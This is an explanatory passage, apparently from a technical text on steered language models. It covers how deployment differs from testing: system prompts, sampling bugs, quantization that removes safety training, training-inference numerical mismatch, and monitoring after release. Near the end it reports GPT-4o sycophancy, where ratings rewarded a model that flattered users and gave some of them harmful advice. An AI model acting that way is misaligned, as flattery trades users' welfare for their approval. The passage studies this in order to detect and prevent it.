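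A system prompt can conflict with the user's preference setting. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code that limited final answers to 100 words unless the task required more. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. After users complained, Anthropic removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One of these tests showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after release.

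If helpful answers need detail, a similar limit could cancel much of the effect of a high helpfulness weight in a steered model. The developer should measure the span on each objective both with and without the exact system prompt that users will get.

Sampling can also differ between test and use, for example if only the test always picks the most probable token. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) shows that software faults can change sampling too, describing a bug that sometimes excluded the most probable token. If three tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, excluding the first raises the others to 67% and 33%. Anthropic's evaluations did not capture the decline that this and two other bugs caused, which users had reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

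Developers often compress a model before release through quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits. This rounds the parameters and may undo small changes from training. If the rounding step is 0.1 and training has moved a parameter from 0.42 to 0.44, both values round to 0.4. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) found that 3-bit storage produced bias on 6–21% of test items where the original model had shown none. Perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by less than 11% for the most resilient model, so it was a poor indicator of the new bias. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites research in which quantization removed trained safety behavior while perplexity stayed low.

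Compressing a reward model can cause similar problems. For example, a model can remain 80% accurate after compression even though a tenth of its choices have changed, if five of 100 go from right to wrong and five others go from wrong to right. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) uses the margin between two answers' scores to predict which choices will change. In a steered model, when the weight is near the point at which a conflicting pair's label switches, the pair's weighted scores are almost equal, so small rounding errors could easily reverse the choice.

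### When training and generation software disagree

Online training usually uses two programs. A fast one generates the answers, and another computes their probabilities and updates the parameters. With the same parameters, both should give every token the same probability, but they round numbers and order their calculations differently. For example, the common 16-bit format BF16 has no value between 1 and about 1.0078. Adding 0.003 to 1 twice, with rounding after each step, gives 1, but adding 0.006 at once gives 1.0078.

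*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the disagreement is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many subnetworks for each token. A tiny numerical difference can change which subnetworks are active.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) measured the effect on one such model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, in training on mathematics. One run used vLLM, a popular generation program. The other used VeXact, which the researchers built to match the training software exactly:

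| | Training reward | Validation reward |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, before its decline | 0.574 | 0.293 |
| vLLM, after its decline | 0.255 | 0.067 |
| VeXact | 0.753 | 0.534 |

The vLLM run improved until about step 280 and then got worse, while the VeXact run kept improving. The runs differed only in their generation software, so this is strong evidence that numerical disagreement alone can ruin a training run.

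The usual training metrics may not reveal the problem. In a GRPO run with a smaller model, the training reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 in the first 650 steps, but the estimated KL divergence between the policy and its own recent version stayed close to that of the healthy run.

The mismatch between the training and inference programs can also matter after a successful run, because training optimizes the parameters for one and users get answers from the other. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, call this the deployment gap. They made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller by switching from BF16 to FP16, a number format with eight times finer steps. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the model trained in FP16 scored 39%, compared with 34% for the best BF16 model, which was trained with a correction for the mismatch.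 But the BF16 run also learned more slowly, so the deployment gap may explain only part of the difference.

Qi and colleagues also saw the mismatch grow before unstable runs collapsed, so logging it may give early warning. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the purely numerical part as roughly constant during training. The other part grows with each update and comes from training on answers generated by a slightly older version of the policy.

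These experiments used mathematical rewards, and the effects may differ in size for helpfulness or harmlessness. Ordinary DPO trains on fixed pairs, so it avoids the instability caused by generating answers in different software. Users of the deployed model can still get slightly different probabilities from those the developer optimized.

### Monitoring after release

Once a model is in use, the developer can measure its behavior on real prompts, with the real system prompt and software. Monitoring can also reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, as it did with the goblins. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to detect such problems from how users respond.

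Developers can study only some of the conversations people have with a deployed model. Williams and colleagues had to leave out temporary chats, business and API traffic, conversations with attachments, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for model improvement. Rare failures are also easy to miss. A failure that occurs once in every 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

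Finding the cause of a change is harder still. Rates of bad behavior often varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next, but OpenAI also updated system prompts during those periods. Anthropic had similar trouble with three bugs in August 2025, when complaints about Claude at first looked like normal variation. One bug affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first and 16% at its worst. Privacy rules limited which conversations the engineers could read, and the overlapping bugs produced contradictory reports.

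Users of a steered model choose their own preference settings, so comparing satisfaction between settings is misleading. People who put all the weight on harmlessness may ask different questions from those who put it all on helpfulness. Randomly assigning users to the new or the old model, while letting them keep their chosen weights, gives a fair comparison of the two models, but it doesn't establish whether satisfaction is the right thing to measure.

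*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* objects that thumbs ratings and A/B tests themselves reward sycophancy, and that similar failures will occur wherever the behavior that gives the best typical outcome differs from the behavior that gives the best average outcome. Suppose a flattering model raises the welfare of 90 out of 100 users by 1 point each, but gives the other 10 harmful advice that lowers their welfare by 20 points each. The model wins 90% of the votes but lowers average welfare by 1.1 points. It may win even more votes if some of those 10 users like the advice when they get it.

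The objection is a good reason not to treat approval as the goal, but ratings can still help find faults because, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI proposed giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, which helps if users come to regret bad advice but not if they never learn that it was bad. Developers therefore also need checks that do not depend on the user's approval, such as having experts judge whether a sample of the advice was correct.
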